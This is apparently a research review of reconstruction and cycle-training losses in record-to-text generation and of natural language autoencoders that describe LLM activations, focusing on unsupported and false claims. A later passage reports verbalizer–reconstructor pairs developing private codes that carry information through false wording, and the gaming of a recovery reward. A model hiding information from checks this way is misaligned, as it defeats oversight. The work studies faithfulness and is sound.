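The generator with the reader stated more facts in slightly shorter sentences, but a larger share of them were unsupported. By these averages, the plain generator stated about 225 facts in 50 sentences, 9 of them unsupported, while the generator with the reader stated about 260, 18 of them unsupported. About a quarter of the extra facts were unsupported. The rise from 9 to 18 could be chance in such a small sample, but there is no sign that the reader reduced the number of unsupported facts.

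The extra facts were mostly ones that a human writer would choose. The plain generator included 67% of the facts in the human-written sentences, and the generator with the reader included 78%. For both generators, 89% of the facts in their output also appeared in the human-written sentences. The reader seems to have made the output more like human writing in general. The slight fall in precision is not surprising, since the human-written sentences have a precision of only 0.81.

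These precision figures combine contradictions and additions, but two of the paper's examples show them separately. The racing driver Bob Cortner died in 1959, according to his record. The plain generator called him a boxer who died in 2005, while the generator with the reader got both facts right. For the jazz musician Joseph "Flip" Nuñez, the plain generator added "trumpeter" and the generator with the reader added "drummer". Both additions are false, since the reference text calls him a pianist.

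The improvement in BLEU and coverage may come from learning a second, related task rather than from recovering the record, because the loss affects the generator only through the shared weights. A third generator, whose reader learned from human-written sentences instead of generated ones, would have tested this, but the paper does not include one.

### Basketball summaries

Wiseman and colleagues tested their reconstruction loss on a generator with *joint copying*, in which the network chooses among the box score's entries and all the words in the vocabulary at once. They compared this generator with one that uses *conditional copying*, in which the network first decides whether to copy and, if so, chooses only among the entries. The "variation term" in the table is the extra penalty on differences between a block's three predictions.

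| Text | Extracted facts in the box score, greedy decoding | The same, beam of five | Supported facts per sentence (raters) | Contradicted facts per sentence (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint copying | 47.6% | 47.0% | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| With reconstruction | 57.8% | 62.1% | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| With reconstruction and variation term | 60.7% | 57.5% | 2.43 | 1.16 |
| Conditional copying | 68.9% | 71.1% | 3.05 | 1.48 |

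Reconstruction improved precision by 10 to 15 points on the automatic measure, but conditional copying scored higher. The template system scored far higher than both, at 99%.

The raters' counts are more favourable to reconstruction. With the variation term, it halved the number of contradicted facts per sentence, to fewer than with conditional copying. It also increased the number of supported facts, so the generator did not become more accurate just by stating less. Precision, taken as the share of supported facts among those supported or contradicted, rose from 42% to 68%, about the same as the 67% for conditional copying. Conditional copying produced more facts of both kinds, so the two methods differ mainly in how many facts they state.

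The paper reports that the version with the variation term differed significantly from plain joint copying in both supported and contradicted facts. It reports no significant difference between that version and conditional copying, or between plain joint copying and reconstruction without the variation term. The benefit of the variation term is also uncertain because the term raised automatically measured precision with greedy decoding but lowered it with a beam size of five. The raters saw only text from greedy decoding.

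Neither measure counts additions, so a generator could have mentioned more home crowds and losing streaks without scoring worse. Omissions are hard to define because a summary is selective. The closest measure of them is the share of facts in the human summary that the generated summary also states. This share rose only from 22.5% to 24.1% with reconstruction and the variation term.

### Reconstruction combined with copying

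Wang later combined conditional copying with a reconstruction loss, a combination Wiseman and colleagues had not reported. Wang's generator first selects entries from the box score, then writes about them using conditional copying. Adding the reconstruction loss, in which a small network finds the table cell for each number in the text, raised the share of extracted facts that were correct from 94.2% to 95.7%, removing about a quarter of the errors. BLEU rose from 23.9 to 24.4, and the summaries contained slightly more facts, so reconstruction seems to add a little to copying.

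The percentages in Wang's manual check make its results look more convincing than they are. The percentages match whole numbers of sentences only if the paper swapped the totals for the two systems. If so, sentences with wrong claims fell from 27 of 228 to 22 of 246, which could easily be chance. Repetition fell from 21 sentences to 9, which is better evidence of an effect. Incoherent sentences fell from 12 to 5, but ungrounded sentences did not become rarer.

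Wang also tested cleaner training data. The cleaning removed passages with no statistic from the box score, which cut the average training summary from 334 words to 206. Three existing generators, trained on the original and the cleaned summaries, were then tested on the original games:

| Generator | Correct facts, original training texts | Correct facts, cleaned training texts |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional copying | 74.8% | 79.9% |
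| Selecting entries first, then conditional copying | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| With a memory for each player and team | 91.9% | 93.1% |

For the generator that selects entries first, cleaning removed about a third of the errors, slightly more than the reconstruction loss did on the new dataset. It barely changed the number of facts per summary (34.3 before, 33.5 after). BLEU fell from 16.5 to 10.3, mainly because the outputs were much shorter than the original human summaries. This comparison probably understates the value of cleaning, because the extractor cannot detect the historical claims and schedules that cleaning removed.

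### Company descriptions

Qader and colleagues compared a generator trained only on matched pairs with one that also learned from unmatched records and texts through both cycles. Sixteen people read ten summaries each, from a sample of 40, along with the infoboxes. They gave scores from 1 to 5:

| Text | Coverage | Correct meaning | Lack of repetition | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs only | 2.26 | 3.28 | 3.67 | 4.11 |
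| With reconstruction losses | 2.87 | 3.67 | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| Reference texts | 3.42 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.13 |

The paper marks only the rise in coverage as significant. The higher score for correct meaning weakly suggests that unsupported statements became less common, but the question does not separate contradictions from additions.

According to the researchers, the generator trained only on pairs writes needlessly long texts with many unsupported facts and repetitions, while the other generator's texts are shorter and less noisy. The two descriptions of Federal Realty fit this account well, but the ratings do not support the claim about repetition, because the two generators' scores for it are almost the same.

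The generator with reconstruction losses also had much more training data, because it saw the 24,500 unmatched texts and records as well as the matched pairs. The extra text alone could have taught it more company vocabulary and more ways to phrase a slot. No generator used the extra texts without the reconstruction cycle, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the losses from the effect of the additional data.

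Neither generator had a copy mechanism. The researchers report that the one with reconstruction losses matched the best generators from the 2018 study of the same corpus in coverage and grammar, but scored slightly lower for correct meaning and lack of repetition. They think the copy mechanism in the earlier study probably explains the gap. This is weak evidence for copying, because the two sets of ratings come from separate experiments.

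### Which of the losses helped

Qader and colleagues also removed one loss at a time, using the restaurant descriptions because the reference texts in that dataset are cleaner. The reader's F1 score measures how accurately the reader extracts slots from human-written text.

| Training | Generator's BLEU | Reader's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs only | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| All four losses | 0.64 | 0.80 |
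| Without the record-text-record loss | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Without the text-record-text loss | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Without the text loss on matched pairs | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Without the record loss on matched pairs | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The record-text-record loss hardly affected the generator's BLEU, and not only because its weight was small (0.1). With a weight of 1, BLEU was 0.63 instead of 0.64 on restaurants and 0.08 instead of 0.09 on companies.

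Removing the text-record-text loss did far more damage, lowering BLEU to 0.50, below the 0.60 from training on matched pairs alone. So the record-text-record loss seems to have made the generator worse when no cycle ended in human-written text. One possible reason is the biased gradient. Another is that the two models began to encode records in text differently from human writers, which would also explain why the reader got worse at extracting records from human-written text. The paper does not test either explanation.

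The matched pairs mattered much more for companies than for restaurants. When the researchers reduced the weight of the ordinary text loss from 1 to 0.1, with both cycle losses at 1, BLEU stayed at about 0.64 on restaurants but fell from 0.08 to 0.04 on companies. The cycles seem to depend heavily on matched pairs when the texts and records are only loosely related.

These experiments measure similarity to human-written text, and the text-record-text loss directly trains the generator to reproduce such text. BLEU could therefore rise without any fall in unsupported statements, and even when the output omits a fact. For a restaurant called The Cricketers, the generator trained only on pairs expressed all eight slots. The one trained with reconstruction losses left out that the restaurant is not family-friendly, but its opening, "the cricketers is a restaurant providing chinese food", follows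 the wording of the reference text more closely.

The gain in BLEU from the reconstruction losses shrank as the researchers increased the number of matched pairs from about 1,000 to 10,000.

### Cycle training with 100 pairs

The most impressive results come from Wang and colleagues, who alternated between training a T5 generator and training a T5 reader. They compared three ways of training the generator: on 100 matched pairs, on the same pairs followed by cycle training on unmatched data, and on all the matched pairs. Two experts counted the errors in a sample of outputs, and the researchers divided each count by the number of triples in the record:

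| Training | Contradictions per 100 triples | Additions per 100 triples | Omissions per 100 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | 8.05 | 14.84 | 21.39 |
| 100 pairs, then cycle training | 0.49 | 2.57 | 3.36 |
| All pairs | 2.08 | 11.48 | 8.46 |

Cycle training reduced all three kinds of error by more than 80% compared with training on 100 pairs. It also did better than training on all the pairs, most clearly for additions.

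The sample is small. The experts checked 204 texts, which is 17 for each kind of training on each of four datasets. Two of the datasets, WTQ and WSQL, consist of facts from Wikipedia tables, and they supply most of the additions:

| Dataset | Additions, 100 pairs | Additions, with cycle training | Additions, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 7.21 | 1.47 | 6.72 |
| E2E restaurants | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
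| WTQ | 15.69 | 0.00 | 24.51 |
| WSQL | 35.29 | 8.82 | 14.71 |

A single addition would produce the WebNLG figure of 1.47 if both experts marked it in a text about four triples. With only 17 texts, a few more errors would change the comparison a lot. The amount of data in "all pairs" also varies widely, from 35,426 pairs for WebNLG to 526 for WSQL. WTQ has 3,253 training pairs but 5,013 different predicates, so even the generator trained on all the pairs had seen very few examples of most predicates.

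The experts did not count an addition if the same fact appeared in the reference text. Sedgwick's stock exchange listing, for example, would not have counted. All three generators may have produced more statements unsupported by the record than the experts counted.

The automatic scores confirm that cycle training improves on training with 100 pairs, but not that it beats training with all pairs. On WebNLG, the overlap score PARENT, averaged over five runs, was 41.4 with 100 pairs, 46.1 with cycle training and 45.7 with all pairs. The last two scores are nearly the same, although the experts counted more than four times as many additions with all pairs as with cycle training. PARENT gives credit for facts in the reference text, so it could miss part of a real difference, but a gap this large in the human counts needs to be checked on a bigger sample.

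As in the company study, cycle training had access to extra texts, but this study included a partial control. The researchers first trained another T5 to fill in hidden stretches of words in the target texts, then trained it on the 100 pairs. On WebNLG, this model scored 33.4 BLEU, no better than the 33.6 from training on the 100 pairs alone, while cycle training reached 41.8. The generator therefore has to learn from the texts together with records, not from the texts alone.

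### Why additions fell

The record-text-record loss trains only the reader here, so it cannot directly explain the fall in additions. Additions more likely fell because the records the reader extracts match the human-written texts better than the original records do.

If the reader extracts every fact in a sentence, training on the sentence and its extracted record no longer teaches the generator to add facts. This can also reduce omissions. If the original record lists a film's length but the sentence does not mention it, training on the original pair teaches the generator to leave the length out. The extracted record does not contain the length, so training on the new pair does not teach that omission.

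This would explain why cycle training could produce fewer additions and omissions than training on all the original pairs. It also fits the other evidence on training texts, including Wang's cleaned basketball summaries and the chart study in which filtering the training texts removed most of the additions.

The WebNLG results don't fit this explanation well. Priyanka and colleagues chose WebNLG partly because its texts and triples already match almost perfectly, so re-extracting the records should bring little benefit. Yet additions there were also lower with cycle training (1.47 against 6.72). This could be chance, since there were only 17 texts per generator, or cycle training could help in some other way.

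A direct test would be to extract records from the texts once, with a good extractor, and train a generator on the resulting pairs without a cycle. If additions fell as much as they do with the cycle, the cycle would be useful only for building an extractor from little data. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### How closely the texts and records must correspond

Wang and colleagues made their unmatched data by separating existing pairs and shuffling them, so the collection of texts still contained a description of every record. To find out how much this helped, they ran an experiment with no matched pairs, in which they took half of WebNLG's records and replaced some of the corresponding texts with unrelated ones.

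| Share of texts that correspond to the records | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7 | 34.3 |
| 25% | 32.2 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 35.8 | 43.1 |
| 75% | 36.9 | 43.5 |
| 100% | 37.4 | 43.8 |

Most of the benefit had appeared by 50%, and the researchers suggest that many natural collections, such as infoboxes and Wikipedia articles, would meet this condition. However, even the unrelated texts came from WebNLG, whose short sentences closely follow a few triples. A collection of real company articles would differ from its records in style and detail as well as subject.

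Cycle training without matched pairs needs a reasonable amount of data. On WSQL, which has 526 training examples, it scored only 4.0 BLEU, compared with 23.3 for ordinary training on 100 matched pairs. When cycle training started with those 100 pairs, it scored 25.6.

*CycleGT*, the earlier system by Guo and colleagues, used no matched pairs. On the 2017 version of WebNLG it scored 55.5 BLEU, compared with 56.4 for the same T5 generator trained on the matched pairs. Its texts and records also came from shuffled pairs, and the data identified the names in each text for the reader. In the 2020 WebNLG competition, *CycleGT* scored 44.6, below the best system's 54.0, but most of its competitors had used the matched pairs.

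*CycleGT* also reports results on GenWiki, a collection of 1.3 million unmatched Wikipedia texts and database records on the same topics. An alternative to a cycle is to train on texts and records paired by the names they share. This gave a BLEU score of 35.0 on the full collection, compared with 41.3 for *CycleGT*. On a more closely aligned selection, the scores were 30.1 and 41.6.

According to figures that Priyanka and colleagues cite, 58.1% of GenWiki's triples do not appear in the paired text, and 65.1% of the text cannot be guessed from the triples. Cycle training seems to be a good way to avoid relying on such poorly matched pairs. Guo and colleagues did not count unsupported statements, though, so a higher BLEU score is the only evidence that their generator improved.

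### Large language models and recent systems

Wang and colleagues' experiments and *CycleGT* on WebNLG used T5-base as the generator. It has about 220 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a large language model to describe records with a reward for recovering the records from the text. The closest recent work trains a small specialized model or uses recovery only as a check.

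In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a generator with under a million parameters to explain certificates. A certificate is a structured proof or counterexample that shows whether a system obeys a rule, for example by listing the states that a financial process passes through. The generator copies the names of states from the certificate, and a reader turns the explanation back into a certificate. A program then calculates the share of recovered facts that were in the original certificate.

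This check is better designed to catch added content than the usual loss. If the explanation mentions an extra state and the reader extracts it, the score falls. The cycle enforces accuracy "by construction", as the researchers claim, only if the reader extracts the extra content and the certificate format can represent it. An invented comment on why a transaction failed, for example, would not affect the score.

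On 420 test certificates, the system scored 90.0%, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairs of prompted language models. Most of that lead came from a procedure that uses the checking program to choose between decoding settings for different certificates, not from the training loss. With its best single decoding setting, the trained generator scored only 61.7%. The same kind of check therefore helped choose the outputs and also produced the final score.

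The trained generator also learned alongside its reader, which could make its explanations easier to recover without making them more accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound because their reader wrongly rejects 3.6% of good explanations, but that would be right only if the reader never accepted a bad one.

*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026) used a round trip only as a check. A language model turned 1,190 patient records with 11 fields each into clinical notes, corrected the notes against the records, and then extracted the values again. On average, 94.6% of the fields matched, but only 45% of the records matched in every field. The published figures imply that another 50% had exactly one wrong field.

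Such a check can miss unsupported comments, as in one of their sample notes. The prompt prohibited introducing medical assumptions, but the note includes comments that the patient's blood pressure "may contribute to her cardiovascular risk profile" and that her blood sugar suggests no immediate concern about diabetes. These comments do not change any of the 11 fields, so they cannot lower the score.

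The note also describes chest pain of "type 4, indicative of typical angina". In the paper's list of categories, typical angina comes first and "asymptomatic" fourth. If the codes follow that order, the note contradicts the record, but an extractor could still recover the correct code from "type 4".

Two other recent methods use cycles for different purposes. *Data Overdose?* (2025) extracts facts from sentences, has a language model rebuild each sentence from them, and compares it with the original to test the extractor rather than the generator. *MIH-TCCT* (2025) trains language models to translate between descriptions of events and computer code, to reduce conflicts with the input. It does not use the kind of records discussed here.

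Researchers have also tried rewarding support directly. *RSAT* (2026) trained six small language models to answer questions about tables and cite the relevant cells. Part of the reward came from an entailment classifier that checks whether the cited cells support each statement. By the study's measure, answers were 3.7 times as faithful as after ordinary fine-tuning, and when the parts of the reward were tested separately, only the entailment part was essential. Unlike a reconstruction loss, an entailment reward applies to any unsupported statement the classifier can detect, even one that doesn't make the record harder to recover. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also target support directly, but through revision instead of a reward. A checker lists missing and inconsistent facts, and a language model revises the text with the source triples as "the only facts allowed".

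### Effects by type of error

The table gives results first without and then with the reconstruction loss or cycle training. Wiseman and colleagues' second figure also includes the variation term. Wang and colleagues' first figure is for training on 100 pairs.

| Study | Contradictions | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisholm and colleagues, biographies | not separated from additions: precision 0.96 → 0.93 | not separated from contradictions | coverage 0.55 → 0.62 |
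| Wiseman and colleagues, basketball | 2.31 → 1.16 per sentence | not counted | share of the human summary's facts included: 22.5% → 24.1% |
| Wang, basketball | wrong claims in 11.8% → 8.9% of sentences | ungrounded content in 3.1% → 3.3% of sentences | share of the human summary's facts included: 55.2% → 56.9% |
| Qader and colleagues, companies | not separated from additions: rating for correct meaning 3.28 → 3.67 | not separated from contradictions | coverage rating 2.26 → 2.87 |
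| Wang and colleagues, four datasets | 8.05 → 0.49 per 100 triples | 14.84 → 2.57 per 100 triples | 21.39 → 3.36 per 100 triples |
| Guo and colleagues, WebNLG and GenWiki | not counted | not counted | not counted |

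## A test with recovery as the main goal: describing a network's internal states

In most of the experiments on records, the generator also learned from human-written texts, so the effect of the reconstruction loss is hard to isolate. It is easier to isolate in *natural language autoencoders*, where one language model describes the internal state of another. After an initial supervised stage, training rewards little except how well a reader can recover the state from the description.

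### Activations instead of records

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token in the text it reads. This list, called an *activation*, holds some of what the model has worked out so far, including information it will use to choose the next words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a *verbalizer* to describe an activation in text and a *reconstructor* to recover the activation from that text. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The verbalizer corresponds to the generator and the reconstructor corresponds to the reader, so their training corresponds to a record-text-record cycle.

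In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The verbalizer's text for the line break mentions a rabbit several times, and the model then ends the second line with "rabbit". The text also quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt.

An activation has no named fields, such as founder or headquarters, to compare with the text, so researchers check the explanation against the passage the model was reading. This check is indirect because the activation may have lost details that are in the passage and may contain things the passage does not state, such as a planned rhyme. The check also cannot settle claims about what the model intends or believes. In these studies, "unsupported" therefore usually means unsupported by the passage.

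### Training for recovery

Let $h$ be an activation, scaled to length 1, and let $\hat{h}(z)$ be the reconstructor's prediction from the text $z$. Training minimizes the average squared distance between them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Researchers usually report recovery as the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares this error with the error from always predicting the average activation $\bar{h}$:

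$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

If predicting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect recovery gives 1.

Training has a supervised start followed by a repeated cycle:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
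2. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation in a batch.
3. The reconstructor predicts the activation from each text. A smaller error earns a higher reward, and reinforcement learning makes the better texts more probable.
4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step on the same texts, with the original activations as targets.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula for $L$ does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without the supervised start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The supervised start and a penalty for moving too far from the resulting model keep the text in ordinary English.

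### What the first study found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations contained information that the activation should hold, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. Scores on five such tests rose during training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%.

The explanations also contained many false claims about the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and the quality of the writing declined. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the subject. For instance, the verbalizer's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that was not in the passage.

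To find out whether recovery depends on the truth of a claim, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims hurt recovery more than deleting false ones, yet training did not gradually remove false claims. Deleting related false claims also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that some false claims survive because they help recovery. For example, a wrong title from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor identify the subject, so keeping it may increase the reward. Both differences are averages over noisy data, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

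### More useful and less reliable

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A language model judged the explanations in three separate tests. To test usefulness, the judge sees only the explanation and answers questions about the passage, its continuation or the model's behaviour. To test support, it checks each claim in the explanation against the passage. To test writing quality, it again sees only the explanation and counts defects such as repetition and conflicting statements.

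One passage says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It correctly conveys that the passage is about to give someone's real name, which helps predict the next words, but all three names are wrong.

The four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination on a larger scale. The judge, given only their explanations, picked the true continuation of a passage out of ten options 97% to 99% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the checkable claims in those explanations were unsupported or contradicted.

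In the repeated training runs, usefulness, unsupported claims and writing defects all rose. Lek and colleagues combined unsupported claims and writing defects into an index, which correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, and part of the index measures bad writing. In the Claude models, by contrast, the rate of false claims stayed flat. The models and judges were different, so it is unclear whether better recovery generally increases false claims or merely fails to reduce them.

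During training, the explanations became more specific to their passages, but this made them only moderately more helpful. In one test, the researchers paired similar passages that give opposite answers to a question, such as who lent a book to whom. They compared the judge's answers when it had the right explanation, the other passage's explanation, or none. With the right explanation, the typical probability of the correct answer rose during training from roughly 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the growth in the researchers' main score came from the other passage's explanation becoming more misleading.

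More training does not always help, either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B and tracked their scores on several tests over 500 steps. All the scores rose in the first 100 steps. After that, it became harder to tell from the explanations how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written, even though recovery kept improving.

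One possible reason is that copying the passage helps recovery without explaining much. A version that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the passage and no explanation reached an FVE of 0.64. The passage does at least support a quotation, but a high recovery score does not show that the text adds anything to the passage.

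### Recovering a distribution instead of a point

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual loss also ignores some useful information. Many activations can be compatible with the same text. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of those activations, and the reconstructor must predict a single vector $u$ of length 1, its lowest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

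The lowest possible error here depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A text that conveys "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left average to zero, just as all four do. The lowest error is 2 with or without the text, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

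Their alternative, called Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for narrowing down the distribution of possible activations. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the activation:

$$x = a h + b \epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

The reconstructor estimates the activation from the noisy vector $x$ and the text. In the paper's example, the true direction is right, $(1, 0)$, and the noisy vector, after dividing by $a$, is $(0.55, 0.5)$. With $b/a = 0.6$, right has a probability of 0.51 and up has 0.44, so the best estimate is about $(0.48, 0.41)$. The text "horizontal" rules out up, which raises the probability of right to 0.95. The estimate moves to $(0.91, 0)$, and the squared error falls from 0.44 to 0.01.

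The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2} \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x, \lambda, z) \rVert^2\right] d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is high when there is little noise. Apart from a term that does not depend on the text, $R$ is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text. The word "horizontal" halves the number of possible directions, so it raises the average reward by about $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

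The table compares the two methods. "Properties" is accuracy on questions about the passage, such as its topic and grammar. "Behaviour" is an F1 score for predicting whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Model | Training | Properties | Behaviour | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | single vector | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
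| Qwen2.5-7B | distribution | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | single vector | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | distribution | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | single vector | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | distribution | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The new reward lowered the share of bad claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points with little change in usefulness, although predictions of behaviour got slightly worse for two of the models. Most checkable claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

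It is not clear why false claims became less common. The mathematical argument shows that the new reward captures more information about the activation, but the reward still never compares a claim with the passage. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can favour unsupported wording. They also note that the runs differed in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

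### What the recovery score shows about single claims

An explanation contains several claims but gets one score. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much each claim contributes by changing it to a false alternative and leaving the rest of the text alone. For a claim $c$ in an explanation $z$, the measure is

$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $r$ is the recovery score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the text with that one claim changed. If $\Delta(c)$ is close to zero, the score would have been about the same had the claim been false.

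The explanations from one of Anthropic's released autoencoders had a recovery score of 0.84, but of the 1,517 specific claims in them, only 2.1% changed the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% changed it by more than 0.02. These percentages are lower bounds because the score is not very sensitive. In a separate control, where the activation was known to contain a topic, a similar method detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would still be below 10%.

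The score held up after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so recovery seems to depend on the general subject. This is partly because the activation often lacks the details. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activation directly, was about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the overall topic.

This resembles the mismatch between infoboxes and Wikipedia articles. For the initial supervised training, Claude writes summaries from the passage, so they can contain names and quotations that the activation does not. The verbalizer learns to produce such details whether or not it can read them from the activation. Recovery training then has little effect on these details, because changing them barely affects the score. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, but Lek and colleagues cite related evidence. In one experiment, autoencoders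 that started from different versions of the initial summaries reached similar recovery scores, although their explanations differed in plausibility.

Dingeto also ran experiments that are more like those on records. Small networks read stories and marketplace descriptions made by filling slots in a template, so the correct value of every slot was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the score depended on false wording. One code used a slot that the network had not yet read when it produced the activation.

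Testing with a second reconstructor, which had never trained with the verbalizer, revealed the codes. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded slots affected the score, compared with only 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims still affected the score with the independent reconstructor, so it was not simply worse at the task.

Evidence from full-sized models is more reassuring on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced recovery only slightly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an unrelated model rewrite explanations and found almost no drop in recovery. As with records, though, paraphrasing would not remove a code made of false facts, so an independent reconstructor is a better test for one.

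Denamganaï also compared two tasks that are easy to confuse, using the reconstructor's score for both. The first was to match an activation with its own explanation instead of one written for a different conversation. The correct explanation scored better in all 320 comparisons. The second was to choose between the explanation and a version with one false claim added or substituted. The original scored better only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance.

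The second test used only 35 cases and treated the verbalizer's own explanation as the true one. These explanations contain many false claims, so some of the "true" versions were probably false too, which would push the result towards 50%. But two other choices made the test easier. It used the reconstructor that had trained with the verbalizer, and it compared each prediction with the real activation, which a person reading the explanation never sees.

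### Identifying a state without describing it

These tests concern claims about the passage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem is worse for claims about what an activation does. Its example is an explanation that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might also leave it unchanged.

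The London company's invented founder is a similar case. The second part could still affect the score if its words shifted the predicted vector, but the effect would depend on the direction of the shift, not on whether the statement was true.

Šekrst and Geld argue that if the score in the deletion test measured truth, it should treat related and unrelated false claims alike. The results instead fit a simpler account, in which a claim helps if it leads the reconstructor to the right region, and true claims help more because they usually lead closer. The test covered only claims about the passage, so it provides no evidence about whether claims about the model's reasoning are accurate.

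One objection is that editing an explanation can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and similar alternatives in the explanation of the couplet. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two predicted vectors to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often wrote "mouse" or "house" instead, although the method worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice of rhyme, but it comes from the model's behaviour after the change, not from the recovery score. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of experiment and propose making it a routine check and marking any untested claim about an activation's role as a hypothesis.

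### Rewarding accuracy directly

If recovery does not penalize false claims, training can add a reward that does. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the passage and several possible continuations, and score its accuracy from 1 to 9. After 500 training steps without this score, they added it to the recovery reward for a final 50 steps. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Most other test scores did not fall noticeably, though the explanations became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. The same judge model supplied the reward and measured the accuracy, so part of the gain may reflect what that model accepts as accurate.

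Penalizing false claims throughout training worked less well, because the explanations became vague. For example, one passage announces a university event about the Korean language and mentions Cornell gift cards. The standard verbalizer placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbalizer with longer accuracy training described an academic event about Korean language or culture, probably at a university, which is correct but much less specific than the passage. Filtering the training texts for record-based generators had a similar drawback.

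Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that affect recovery. This raised the training score, but the separate claim-by-claim test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units counted in the reward.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, replaced recovery of the activation with recovery of the passage's content. Their model first learns to reproduce a short passage from a single activation. It then writes eight candidates for each activation, and training makes better candidates more probable than worse ones. The score for a candidate $\hat{x}$ is

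$$R(x, \hat{x}) = \lambda_g G + \lambda_d D + \lambda_a A$$

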